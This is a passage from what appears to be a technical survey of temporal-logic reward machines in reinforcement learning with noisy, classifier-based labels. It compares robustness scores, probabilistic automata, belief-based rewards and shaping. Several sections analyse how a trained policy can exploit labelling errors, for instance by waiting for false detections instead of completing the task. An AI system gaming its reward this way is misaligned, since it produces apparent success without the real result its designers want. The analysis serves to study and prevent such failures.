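The switch between formulas creates a jump at the boundary. If 99 steps have a margin of −0.2 and the last has a margin just below zero, "eventually" scores about −0.198. If the last margin is just above zero, so is the score. An arbitrarily small sensor error can therefore change the score by almost 0.2. Once a false reading is above zero, however, its size has little effect on the averaged score. If the last reading were +0.5, the exact score would be 0.5 and the averaged score only 0.005.

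Mehdipour and colleagues also describe earlier scores that average margins over time but keep minima and maxima for "and" and "or". Averaging over 100 equally weighted steps reduces independent noise by a factor of ten, but a plain average no longer represents "eventually" or "always". For example, one excellent step among 99 poor ones gives a negative score even though the run satisfies "eventually".

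The table compares these scores for "eventually" over 100 steps, with $\beta$ and $k$ set to 1. The third column gives the average score, in standard deviations of the reading error, when every true margin is zero and the errors are independent and normal. The last column gives the score without noise when one step has a margin of +1 and the others −1.

| Score | Positive score proves satisfaction | Random errors only | One brief success |
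|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | Yes | +2.5 | +1.00 |
| Log-sum-exp | No | +5.1 | +3.67 |
| Log-sum-exp minus $\ln 100$ | Yes | +0.5 | −0.94 |
| Weighted average (Gilpin and colleagues) | Yes | +1.0 | −0.86 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean (Mehdipour and colleagues) | Yes | +0.4 | +0.01 |
| Plain average | Yes | 0 | −0.98 |

The guarantee in the second column assumes exact margins. The plain average has this guarantee only for "eventually", because an average can be positive even when some steps violate "always". Apart from the exact maximum, the scores least affected by noise give little or no credit for a brief success. Raising $\beta$ or $k$ restores that credit but moves the noise bias back towards +2.5.

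*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) calls a score for "and" shadow-lifting if, when all its parts are equal, improving any one of them raises the total. The arithmetic-geometric mean has this property, unlike the minimum, but rewarding partial progress too generously can trap learning in a local optimum. A shadow-lifting score cannot be associative, so the result depends on how the parts are grouped. With margins of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the arithmetic-geometric score of a three-part "and" is −0.13 if all three are combined at once, and −0.10 or −0.20 if two are combined first, depending on which two.

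Product-based fuzzy semantics uses values between 0 and 1. It multiplies the values for "and" and "always", and for "or" and "eventually" it computes one minus the product of the values' complements. Small errors therefore accumulate with every step. If a proposition holds throughout 100 steps and each step scores 0.99 instead of 1, the minimum is 0.99 but the product is 0.37. If it never holds and each step scores 0.01 instead of 0, the maximum is 0.01 but the product-based value of "eventually" is 0.63. These numbers match those for yes-or-no labels with a 1% error rate because the arithmetic is the same. A positive product doesn't show that a formula is satisfied, since even a clear violation scores above zero unless one of the values is exactly zero.

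### Learning from the score

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) made an early comparison between maximising the probability of satisfying a formula and maximising the expected robustness score. They simulated a robot with noisy steering and trained it with a form of Q-learning that updates after each complete episode.

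In the first task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a short time. After 300 training episodes, both versions succeeded in all 500 test runs, with mean scores of 0.23 for the probability version and 0.26 for the robustness version. The second task required the robot to keep visiting both a blue and a green region within every four time units. After 1,200 episodes, the robustness version satisfied the formula with probability 1 and had a mean score of 0.11, compared with probability 0 and a mean score of −0.64 for the probability version.

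Jones and colleagues explain the gap by partial credit. A robot that almost keeps up the required cycle earns nothing from a yes-or-no reward but gets a less negative robustness score, which can guide learning before the robot fully succeeds. With unlimited training, the version that maximises the probability of satisfaction would do at least as well on that measure, so the gap reflects a difference in learning speed.

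Under certain conditions, maximising expected robustness provably maximises the probability of satisfaction, but in general the two aims can conflict. A policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 has a lower expected score than one that scores +1 in 90% of episodes and −1 in the rest. All the margins came from simulated positions without labelling error, so the experiment is evidence for graded rewards in general but not evidence that they resist faulty labels.

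### Progress estimates from a vision-language model

Parac and Ardon tested graded scores that come from a learned model. Their optional progress reward uses Generative Value Learning, in which a vision-language model is given an episode's frames in shuffled order and estimates each frame's progress towards a goal. The system obtains an estimate between 0 and 1 for each proposition and its negation, then combines the estimates in a guard by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The agent receives an additional reward when the combined estimate rises.

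In GeoGrid, where the model's yes-or-no labels are highly accurate, the progress reward sometimes sped up early learning when the estimates were accurate. On the task of visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, noise in the estimates hurt final performance. The progress reward did not bring the same benefit on the six-object task or the triangle-avoidance task. Parac and Ardon attribute this to the minimum, which overestimated progress towards the next transition and occasionally produced a misleading reward.

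Better estimates for each proposition would not remove that overestimate. Suppose the agent needs a red object that is not a triangle, and a red triangle is in the next cell. Progress towards "red" is high, and "not a triangle" already holds in the empty cell where the agent stands. The minimum is therefore high, although the red circle the agent needs may be far away and stepping on the triangle would end the task. Satisfying both conditions at once can be much harder than satisfying either alone. In Fainekos and Pappas's analysis, too, the score of a violated "and" can understate how far the signal is from satisfying it. It is unclear why the minimum did not cause the same problem on the ordered triangles, whose guards also combine a colour with a shape.

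"Or" does not have this problem, because the agent only needs to reach the nearer of the two goals. For "reach a red object or a triangle", Parac and Ardon compared the estimates with the order of the frames in 200 optimal episodes. The rank correlation was 0.94 when they took the maximum of separate estimates and 0.93 when they asked the model about the whole condition. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", one estimate for the whole task had a correlation of only 0.54, because the model cannot infer from shuffled frames which stage the agent has already completed. Estimating each stage separately raised the correlation to 0.99.

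Over the full set of tasks, the progress reward had little effect on final success. With Implicit Q-Learning, success went from 87% to 80% for putting the cube in the drawer and from 53% to 58% for the closing task, both within the variation between runs. The way the reward enters training may limit the harm, because Parac and Ardon add only the discounted change in estimated value from one step to the next, a technique called potential-based shaping. In theory, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the estimates are wrong, provided they depend only on the agent's current state. The damage on the ordered triangles would then come from slower or less stable learning, whereas an error in the task reward itself can change which policy is optimal.

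## Computing the probability that a temporal formula is satisfied

A classifier's confidence works poorly as a margin, but it can be used directly as a probability. The designer can then set the reward to the probability that the whole formula holds, given the classifier's output at every step. Suppose the classifier gives $p$ a probability of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent. "Eventually $p$" then holds with probability $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and "never $p$" with probability 0.37. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 at each step would instead make "eventually $p$" false and "never $p$" true.

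### Why the probabilities of subformulas do not multiply

Computing a probability for each part of a formula and multiplying wherever the formula has an "and" can give the wrong result. For "eventually $p$ and never $p$", this gives $0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 0.23$, but the true probability is zero because the two parts contradict each other. For "eventually $p$ and eventually $p$", it gives 0.40 instead of 0.63.

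Multiplication is correct only when the parts are independent. In the Coffee formula, $G\neg d$ and $F(c \wedge F o)$ share no propositions, so their probabilities multiply if the decoration labels are independent of the other two. Multiplication fails inside $F(c \wedge F o)$. Suppose coffee and office each have probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, independently. Treating the event "coffee now, and the office now or later" as independent across steps gives 0.31, but the correct answer is 0.27. These events are dependent because one office visit late in the episode completes the task for every earlier coffee step.

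### Running the automaton on probabilities

The correct probability is the total probability of all label sequences that satisfy the formula. With three propositions and 100 steps, there are $8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, sequences. The compiled automaton makes the sum manageable because sequences that reach the same state can share one running total. If the steps are independent, these totals follow the rule for independent belief updating, and the formula's probability is the total on the accepting states after the last label. For the Coffee machine, this takes at most $100 \times 4 \times 8 = 3{,}200$ multiplications.

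In the example above, without decorations, the machine ends in $u_0$ or $u_1$ with probability 0.366 each and in $u_A$ with probability 0.268. The contradictory formula needs no special treatment because no trace can reach an accepting state in its automaton.

This answer is exact only if the model of dependence between steps is right. A probability of 0.01 at each of 100 steps fits several situations:

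- If every step shows the same unchanging scene, $p$ either always holds or never does, and "eventually $p$" has probability 0.01.
- If the steps are independent, it has probability 0.63.
- If the agent is certain to pass the coffee machine exactly once but could do so at any step, it has probability 1.

The automaton is the same in all three cases, and the classifier's per-step outputs cannot distinguish them. The main approaches differ in how they handle this missing information.

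| Approach | Assumption | What it computes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton on label probabilities | Uncertainty is independent between steps | A probability for each automaton state | Counts repeated evidence as new |
| Belief over remaining formulas | Same | A probability for each formula still to be satisfied | Same, and the number of formulas can grow quickly |
| Confidence level for each predicate | Each predicate's own probability is accurate | A yes-or-no verdict | Leaves the probability of the whole formula unknown |

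### Neural Reward Machines

The automaton calculation is differentiable because it consists of sums and products. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses this to train a classifier without labels. The agent knows the rule, such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", but not what any of these look like. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes the design as a probabilistic relaxation of a reward machine, with probabilities for symbols, states and rewards.

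At each step, the classifier outputs a probability $p_t(i)$ for each symbol $i$. Exactly one symbol holds at a time, and "empty cell" counts as a symbol. With $q_t$ as the row of state probabilities, the machine computes

$$q_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\, q_{t-1} M_i , \qquad r_t = q_t R .$$

The matrix $M_i$ records where symbol $i$ sends each state, $R$ records each state's reward, and $r_t$ gives a probability for each possible reward. Training minimises the cross-entropy between $r_t$ and the rewards the agent receives, and gradients pass back through the matrices to the classifier.

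For "eventually $p$", the predicted probability of success is $P = 1-\prod_t (1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of $p$ at step $t$. In a failed episode the loss is

$$-\ln(1-P) = -\sum_t \ln(1-p_t),$$

which pushes the probability down at every step separately. In a successful episode, the loss $-\ln P$ pushes all the probabilities up, because the reward does not identify the step at which $p$ held. The push on $p_t$ is proportional to $1/(1-p_t)$, so a step with probability 0.9 receives about ten times the push of a step with probability 0.01. An early wrong guess can therefore reinforce itself until a failed episode contradicts it. Failed episodes alone are not enough either, since a classifier that never reports $p$ fits all of them.

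Umili and colleagues found that rewards given only on completion were not very effective for training the classifier. In the three-item task, such a reward shows only that the last observation was one of the three items. They therefore added intermediate rewards based on how far the machine's state was from completion.

They tested agents that received either a pair of coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image of the grid, with five runs per task and method. The agents' training rewards fell between those of a recurrent network without the rule and those of a reward machine with perfect labels, and came close to the latter, especially with coordinates. The environment supplied true rewards throughout, so the agents used the machine's probabilities to track their progress, not as their reward.

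A classifier trained this way can predict every reward correctly and still assign the wrong labels. For example, if the task is to visit three items in any order, a classifier that swaps "pickaxe" and "door" still predicts the correct reward. Umili and colleagues call such a renaming a reasoning shortcut and give an algorithm that finds the shortcuts that no amount of data could rule out.

For the three-item task with five symbols, 24 of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible renamings leave the rewards unchanged, because there are six ways to permute the required items and four ways to assign "gem" and "empty cell", which the task ignores. Only one of the 24 is the correct labelling. The average number of such renamings was 27.3 for tasks built from visits and sequences, and 6 for tasks that also prohibited some items. They all give the right probability of satisfaction for the training task, but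 a classifier that has swapped two items will fail on "pickaxe, then door".

### Many tasks with one classifier

Training on many formulas at once makes such swaps less likely, because a renaming has to fit all of them. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train one classifier through the Neural Reward Machines of 10,000 formulas. They no longer need the intermediate rewards. An episode earns 1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise. The method covers only co-safe formulas, which a finite run can show to be satisfied, so it excludes requirements such as "always eventually $p$".

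The system stops using the probabilities once the agent acts. It takes the classifier's most likely symbol, rewrites the formula as if that symbol were certain, and gives the result to the policy, so the tracking is again deterministic. Pannacci and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors propagate into the formula the policy follows.

The table gives average returns with learned labels, then with true labels. The agents had not trained on the tasks in the last two columns.

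| Environment | Task type | Training tasks | Longer sequences | More sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item grid | Sequences | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Item grid | Sequences with a prohibited item | 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.767 / 0.745 | 0.962 / 0.964 |
| Coloured zones | Sequences | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.930 / 0.983 |
| Coloured zones | Sequences with a prohibited zone | −0.008 / 0.002 | −0.207 / −0.175 | −0.185 / −0.152 |

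On the item grid, the classifier reached its final accuracy within a million frames, 5% of a training run, and using learned labels barely reduced performance. The classifier learned faster on tasks with a prohibited item, which Pannacci and colleagues attribute to the additional signal from violations.

In the coloured zones, which lie on a continuous plane, the classifier's accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100%. Among the tasks the agents could learn, the largest loss was about five points, when more sequences ran in parallel. If 5% of labels were wrong independently, fewer than 1% of 100-step episodes would be free of errors, so the high returns suggest that most mistakes were harmless or easy to repair. This is probably because the classifier mislabels positions just inside a zone, and the agent can move further in. The tasks with a prohibited zone don't show the effect of labelling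 errors, because agents with true labels failed them too.

### Beliefs over the remaining formula

Hatanaka and colleagues keep the alternatives that are lost when an agent uses only the most likely label. Their agent assigns a probability to every formula that might remain to be satisfied, and revises these probabilities by independent belief updating, applied to formulas instead of automaton states.

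In their example, the task is "$a$ then $b$, or $c$ then $d$", and the detector gives $a$ a probability of 0.8 and $c$ a probability of 0.2. The agent now holds two formulas. With probability 0.8, it needs "$b$, or $c$ then $d$", and with probability 0.2 it needs "$d$, or $a$ then $b$". If it next observes $b$ with certainty, the task is complete with probability 0.8.

Rewriting formulas during the episode avoids compiling an automaton in advance, which helps when tasks keep changing. The main experiment drew from more than 197 million possible tasks. But the number of possible remaining formulas can grow quickly within one task. Ten separate goals joined by "and" can leave up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different formulas, one for each set of goals the agent may already have met.

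The test used a 7 by 7 grid with two uncertain cells, where the agent triggered either event $a$ or event $b$. The accurate detector gave one event probability 0.95 and was right 95% of the time. The poor one always gave each event 0.5. The agent saw these probabilities but was not told which detector it had. It could complete the task through an uncertain cell, for a return of 1.4, or by another route, for a return of 1. Going through an uncertain cell and acting on the more likely event should therefore earn about 1.33 with the accurate detector and 0.70 with the poor one. Choosing the route to suit the detector averages about 1.17, while always taking the same route averages about 1.0.

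In the table, a reaction is correct if the agent uses one of the two uncertain cells when the detector is accurate and avoids both when it is poor. The longer tasks are deeper than any in training.

| Agent | Return | Correct reactions (%) | Return, longer tasks | Correct reactions, longer tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, chooses when to query | 1.13 | 95.1 | 1.07 | 86.9 |
| Most likely label only | 0.99 | 49.1 | 0.96 | 48.3 |
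| Belief, queries at every step | 0.99 | 64.5 | 0.91 | 54.9 |

The returns match the calculation well. The agent given only the most likely label earned what a fixed route would earn, because choosing a label discards the difference between a probability of 0.95 and one of 0.5. Constant querying did poorly because, in this test, a query in an empty cell ended the task in failure 10% of the time. When 95% of training episodes used the accurate detector, having the belief did not increase the return.

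The stated reliability of both detectors was correct. A detector with a stated reliability of 0.95 that was right only half the time would be indistinguishable from the accurate one, and the belief would lead the agent into an uncertain cell. Hatanaka and colleagues also leave formulas that can become false, such as "not $a$ until $b$", for further evaluation.

### A confidence level for each predicate

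Chance-constrained logics avoid computing a probability for the whole formula. In *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) define probabilistic signal temporal logic, in which a predicate counts as true at step $t$ if its probability exceeds $1-\epsilon_t$. The ordinary rules for "and", "always" and "eventually" then apply to these yes-or-no results.

Their main example is a quadrotor that must fly beneath a ceiling whose position it has to learn from its sensors. A Bayesian classifier describes the boundary by uncertain weights with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. For a position $x_t$, the requirement becomes

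$$\mu_t^{\top}x_t - \Phi^{-1}(\epsilon_t)\,\lVert\Sigma_t^{1/2}x_t\rVert < 0 ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At $\epsilon_t = 0.05$, the classifier's expected output must be at least 1.64 standard deviations on the safe side. The restriction relaxes as new readings reduce the uncertainty. A standard optimiser can handle such constraints, and each planning step in the examples took less than two seconds.

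The formula requires 95% confidence at every step, which is much weaker than 95% confidence in the whole flight. If the errors at 100 steps were independent and each step only just met the requirement, the whole flight would be safe with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. If one shared error caused every failure, that probability would be 0.95. The quadrotor is probably closer to the second case, since its uncertainty concerns a single ceiling, but the logic does not compute the probability that the whole flight is safe.

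"Eventually" fails in the opposite direction. An event with an independent 5% chance at each of 100 steps is almost certain to occur, but the formula counts as false because no single step reaches 95% confidence. Even "$p$ or not $p$" counts as false if $p$ has probability 0.6, since neither part reaches 95%. This is the subformula error again, because the logic applies the threshold to each part before combining the results. Sadigh and Kapoor note that a formula and its negation can both hold or both fail.

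Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, apply thresholds to a belief about the environment's hidden state. A rule might require the probability of being in an unsafe region to fall below 0.1 and stay there. An automaton takes as input which thresholds the belief meets at each step. Bayes' rule handles dependence between steps correctly if the environment model is right, but the automaton still evaluates a sequence of separate beliefs.

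Other work evaluates the formula as a whole. *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) uses a different logic with the same name to compute a probabilistic degree of satisfaction. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2021) define the risk that a random process fails to satisfy a formula robustly. Since this risk is generally hard to compute, they approximate it from above.

### The union bound

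The simplest upper bound needs no assumption about dependence. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. An episode with no label errors gets the right verdict whatever the formula, so

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \sum_{t}\sum_{p} e_{t,p} ,$$

where $e_{t,p}$ is the probability of mislabelling proposition $p$ at step $t$. To keep the total below 5% over 100 steps with one proposition, the error rate must be below 0.05% per step. With the three propositions of the Coffee task, it must be below 0.017%.

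The table compares the bound with the probability of at least one label error in 100 steps, under two kinds of dependence.

| Error rate per step (%) | Union bound (%) | Independent errors (%) | One error repeated throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 63 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 99.4 | 5 |

At low error rates, the bound is hardly stricter than assuming that errors are independent, which would allow an error rate of 0.051% per step instead of 0.05%. When the same error repeats at every step, the bound is a hundred times too strict. It also counts errors that the automaton would ignore. In the CookieWorld experiment with altered labels, only about one altered label in 20 caused a failure.

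For most classifiers, the bound is valid but useless, because at a 1% error rate it only limits the probability of a wrong verdict to at most 1. Among the vision-model labels measured earlier, "red object picked up" had a false-positive rate under 0.01%, which would meet the 0.05% target for false positives. The rate for "on a circle" was 0.6%, which gives a bound of 60% over 100 steps. Confirming with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent labelled steps without a mistake.

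*Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) uses the union bound to plan routes around walls and obstacles whose positions are uncertain. The method first divides the permitted risk equally among the constraints, then moves unused risk to the constraints that limit the plan. The same could work for labels. Allowing a 0.01% risk of error at each of 90 easy steps and 0.41% at each of ten hard ones also adds up to 5%.

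The plans produced by Jha and colleagues were far safer than required. With a permitted violation probability of 0.01, 8 of 10,000 simulated runs violated the constraint, a rate of 0.0008. In a lane-changing task with a limit of 0.015, the measured rate was 0.0004. Adding the violation probabilities of the constraints is exact when no two violations can happen together. Jha and colleagues state that it is exact when the constraints are independent, but if two independent violations each have probability 0.5, the sum is 1, while the probability of at least one is 0.75.

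The bound is more practical for physical distances than for image labels. Under the normal distribution in the quadrotor example, reducing the permitted error probability from 5% to 0.05% per step raises the required clearance from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations, so the vehicle only has to stay about twice as far from the estimated boundary. An agent whose classifier mistakes a decoration for a coffee machine cannot achieve the same hundredfold reduction by staying farther away.

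## From wrong labels to wrong rewards and the policies they teach

When labels determine the reward, training maximises the measured return, which is the true return plus false acceptances minus missed acceptances. The error rates depend on what the agent does, so a policy can also increase its measured return by causing more false acceptances. If the rates were the same for every policy, the best policy would usually still have the highest measured return.

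### Measured return and true return

Suppose a task pays 1 when the reward machine accepts and then ends, so each episode earns 0 or 1. Let $J$ be the probability that a policy truly completes the task and $\hat J$ the probability that the machine accepts. Let $a$ be the probability of acceptance in a failed episode and $b$ the probability of a missed acceptance in a successful one. Then

$$\hat J = J + a(1-J) - bJ = a + (1-a-b)\,J .$$

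If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all policies, measured return increases linearly with true return when $a+b$ is below 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At $a+b=1$ all policies have the same measured return, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.1$, policies that succeed 60% and 80% of the time have measured success rates of 56% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 20 to 17 percentage points, so a learner needs about 1.4 times as many episodes to detect it as with correct labels. If both error rates are 0.3, it needs about six times as many.

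Some real detectors have slopes close to zero. In OGBench-Scene, Parac and Ardon's trained classifier labels 70% of shut windows and 62% of open windows as shut. A reward based on this label alone would have $a=0.62$ and $b=0.30$, so its slope would be only 0.08. The slope for "drawer shut" is 0.71.

If the error rates are known and constant, a designer can undo the distortion by setting the reward to $(1-a)/(1-a-b)$ for an accepted episode and $-a/(1-a-b)$ for any other. The average reward then equals $J$. In the first example, these rewards are 1.12 and −0.06.

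### Error rates that depend on the policy

The formula still holds when each policy has its own $a$ and $b$, but the measured success rates may no longer rank the policies correctly. Two policies for the Coffee task illustrate this. The first fetches coffee and takes a short route to the office past several decorations, and it succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, it hits a decoration after carrying the coffee for about five steps, which leaves little time for a false "office" report, so $a \approx 0.05$. Two events can each go undetected with probability 0.05, so $b \approx 0.1$, and the policy's measured success rate is 0.56.

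The second policy fetches coffee and then stands at the machine for 100 steps. It never delivers the coffee, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01, the detector reports "office" at least once with probability 0.63. The policy's measured return is therefore 0.63, if we ignore false decoration reports.

The first policy would have to succeed about 68% of the time to score as well as the second. The corrected rewards do not help, because they rely on the first policy's error rates. Under them, the second policy would appear to succeed 68% of the time, when its true success rate is zero.

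Training favours the waiting policy because the learning algorithm compares measured returns and has no other information about success. About 400 episodes of each policy are enough to make the difference between 0.56 and 0.63 stand out from chance. The effect of a small change in behaviour is

$$d\hat J = (1-a-b)\,dJ + (1-J)\,da - J\,db .$$

When success is rare, $1-J$ is close to 1, so an increase in false acceptances has almost its full effect. Missed acceptances hardly matter then because there are few successes to miss.

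Early in training, most rewards can be false. If an untrained policy succeeds in 1% of episodes and has the first policy's error rates, about 85% of its reported successes are false. False rewards roughly cancel out if they are equally likely after any behaviour. If they are more likely in one place, or after one habit such as waiting, training teaches the policy to go to that place or repeat that habit. The false-acceptance rate can therefore be much higher at the end of training than when it was measured at the start.

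Discounting gives some protection because false reports take time to arrive and later rewards are worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the waiting policy is worth about 0.43. A policy whose measured return of 0.56 arrives at step 20 is worth more, about 0.46. If that return arrives later than about step 26, the waiting policy is again worth more.

### Rewards that repeat

With a single final reward, a policy that never succeeds can have a measured reward of at most 1. A policy that almost always succeeds, and whose successes almost always register, therefore cannot score much lower. This limit no longer applies when a reward machine gives rewards repeatedly.

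Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step labelled "office", and a patrolling robot visits the office once every 20 steps. With the usual error rates, patrolling earns about 5.7 in 100 steps, 4.75 of it from real visits. Standing in an ordinary empty cell earns about 1, so patrolling still ranks first. But if the detector always mistakes one particular cell for the office, standing there earns 100. If the task instead gave a single final reward, standing there would earn 1, the same as a real success.

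Labelling errors are harder to exploit when each reward requires a full cycle of different events, because the agent needs an error for every stage it skips. In Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid loop task, agents completed as many cycles with the vision model's labels as with true labels, but the trained classifier was almost perfect there, so there were few errors to exploit.

### Three sources of training reward

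In the safest design, used by Li and colleagues, the training reward comes from true labels, so $\hat J = J$ for every policy. In their driving task, a car that reverses through a red light still receives the penalty, even if its tracker missed the violation. If the tracker's labels set the reward, the car could reverse through red lights without penalty.

This design requires a correct verdict on every training episode. Li and colleagues suggest training without true rewards as future work, and two later methods attempt it.

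| Design | True information used in training | Undiscounted return | How the reward can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, noisy tracking (Li and colleagues) | The reward itself | True return | It cannot, though a wrong belief can still mislead the policy |
| Belief-based reward, reliable termination (Parac and colleagues) | When each episode ends, and whether it succeeded | Change in belief in acceptance, minus change in belief in rejection | Belief rises without real progress |
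| Reward from noisy labels (Parac and Ardon) | A labelled sample for estimating error rates | Reward the agent is believed to have earned by the end | Same |

### Rewards computed from a belief

In Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, a true machine would pay 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Since the agent has only a belief over states, the method pays the expected reward of each transition. They prove that this equals

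$$r_t = \big[b_t(u_A) - b_{t-1}(u_A)\big] - \big[b_t(u_R) - b_{t-1}(u_R)\big] .$$

The proof uses the fact that the machine gives a reward only on entering a terminal state and can never leave one. Under independent belief updating, the belief in $u_A$ therefore grows at each step by the probability of entering $u_A$ at that step, and the same holds for $u_R$. Multiplying these increases by their rewards, 1 and −1, gives the formula.

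In the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards, the intermediate beliefs cancel. If both terminal beliefs start at zero, the total is the final belief in $u_A$ minus the final belief in $u_R$.

Parac and Ardon need a more general rule because their filter can withdraw belief from a state after later evidence. For each state $u$ they compute $\alpha_t(u)$, the reward the machine is expected to have paid so far if it is now in $u$. With $C$ as the filter's joint probability of a transition and a report,

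$$\alpha_t(u') = \frac{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\,C(u,u',\hat\sigma_t)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(u)+\delta_r(u,u')\big]}{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\,C(u,u',\hat\sigma_t)} .$$

Here $\delta_r(u,u')$ is the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. The expected total so far is $V_t = \sum_u b_t(u)\,\alpha_t(u)$, and the reward at step $t$ is $V_t - V_{t-1}$. If the belief is always certain, this is the ordinary reward of the tracked machine. For a task that gives a reward of 1 on acceptance, $\alpha$ is 1 in $u_A$ and 0 elsewhere, so $V_t$ is the belief in $u_A$. In a loop, $\alpha$ also counts earlier rewards.

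The drawer lock from the section on beliefs shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for unlocking the drawer. A first report of "unlocked" raises the belief to 0.32, and the agent receives 0.32. If the next step brings no report, the belief falls to 0.02 and the agent receives −0.30. A rule that rewarded each expected transition but never subtracted reward when the belief fell would give the agent about 0.32 for every isolated false report.

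An oscillating belief therefore earns nothing overall, apart from any difference between its first and last values. Discounting weakens this result slightly. With discount factor $\gamma$ and $V_0 = 0$, the discounted return over $T$ steps is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,t-1}V_t + \gamma^{\,T-1}V_T ,$$

so the agent also earns something for the time during which the belief is high. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value in both methods' experiments, a rise of 0.3 that reverses 20 steps later still leaves a gain of about 0.05. Keeping the belief high earns more than letting it rise and fall.

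### Correct beliefs and inflated ones

A belief-based reward can be exactly right on average even when the classifier is poor. If the final belief in $u_A$ is the correct probability of success given everything the agent has observed, its average over episodes equals the true success rate. This holds for every policy, so the agent could raise its return only by succeeding more often. The same is true of $V_T$ for machines that give reward several times.

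The guarantee requires a correct belief under whatever policy the agent follows, and neither method provides one. Their priors stay fixed while the policy changes, and their updates treat repeated errors as new evidence. In Gold Mining, for example, ten digs in a worthless cell followed by a trip to the depot would earn 0.97 under a reward based on independent updating, but 0 under the true reward.

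In an OfficeWorld example from Parac and colleagues, the agent stays at the coffee machine and receives the same reading three times. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96.

This inflation carries through to the reward. A report of "office" from the example sensor is true with probability 0.48, so an agent that goes straight from the coffee machine to the office earns about $0.65 \times 0.48 = 0.31$. An agent that first waits for the two extra readings earns 0.46 for the same delivery.

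Reliable termination can make matters worse in this example. A real delivery ends the episode after a single "office" report. If the sensor always mistakes another cell for the office, the episode continues after the first report there, because the belief in $u_A$ is only 0.46. A second report raises the belief to 0.70, which exceeds Prob-IRM's limit of 0.5 and ends the episode. The agent therefore receives a reward of 0.70 at the false office but only 0.46 at the real one.

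Prob-IRM has the information to prevent this, since it observes whether each finished episode succeeded. It uses that outcome to learn the reward machine and to determine when to replace it, but not to correct the reward. A designer who trusts the outcome signal could base the reward on it instead and use the belief only as an input to the policy.

Parac and colleagues report that inflated beliefs had minimal practical impact in their experiments. Their main experiments used sensors with fixed error probabilities, so agents had no permanently misjudged cell to find.

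### Shaping over beliefs

A single reward at the end gives a learning agent little guidance, so both methods add smaller rewards for progress. They use potential-based shaping, which assigns a potential $\Phi(u)$ to each machine state and averages it over the belief:

$$\tilde\Phi(b) = \sum_u b(u)\,\Phi(u), \qquad \text{extra reward} = \gamma\,\tilde\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \tilde\Phi(b_t) .$$

Parac and colleagues define the potential $\Phi(u)$ as the number of machine states minus the shortest number of transitions from $u$ to $u_A$. In the Coffee machine, $u_0$ and $u_1$ both have a potential of 3, because a label containing both coffee and office leads directly from $u_0$ to $u_A$. Fetching the coffee therefore brings a penalty of 0.03 at $\gamma=0.99$ instead of a bonus. Without that direct transition, which the true labels never trigger, $u_0$ would have a potential of 2 and fetching the coffee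 would bring a bonus of 0.97.

In their test on the Coffee task, shaping sped up learning and slightly raised returns, though final performance was similar without it. They attribute the gains to the intermediate signals for partial completion. This explanation can hold for the coffee stage only if the learned machine lacks the direct transition.

The rejecting state has no path to $u_A$, so its potential is minus infinity in theory. In practice, a large number replaces the infinite distance, so small errors lead to large penalties. If that number were 100, a doubtful "decoration" report that moved 0.05 of the belief from $u_0$ to $u_R$ would reduce the reward by about 5, which is five times the reward for completing the task.

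Parac and Ardon compute potentials by working backwards from the reward and multiplying by 0.9 for each transition. In a three-stage task that pays 1 at the end, the stages have potentials of 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, and terminal states have potential zero. When the agent is certain which stage it is in, the three advances earn 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 instead of 0, 0 and 1. If a false report moves its belief from the first stage to the second and later evidence moves it back, the agent gains 0.073 and then loses 0.088. Agents on GeoGrid also learned faster with shaping of this kind than with the final reward alone.

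Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only for the reward it is added to. If waiting for a false "office" label is the best policy under the measured reward, it remains the best policy after shaping, and the agent may find it sooner.

For tasks that end, the guarantee also requires every terminal state to have the same potential, normally zero. Parac and Ardon's terminal states meet this condition when the final belief is certain. Prob-IRM gives the accepting state $u_A$ the highest potential, so its shaping adds a bonus to episodes that end with the belief on $u_A$, whether or not they succeeded.

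### The same reward with different learning algorithms

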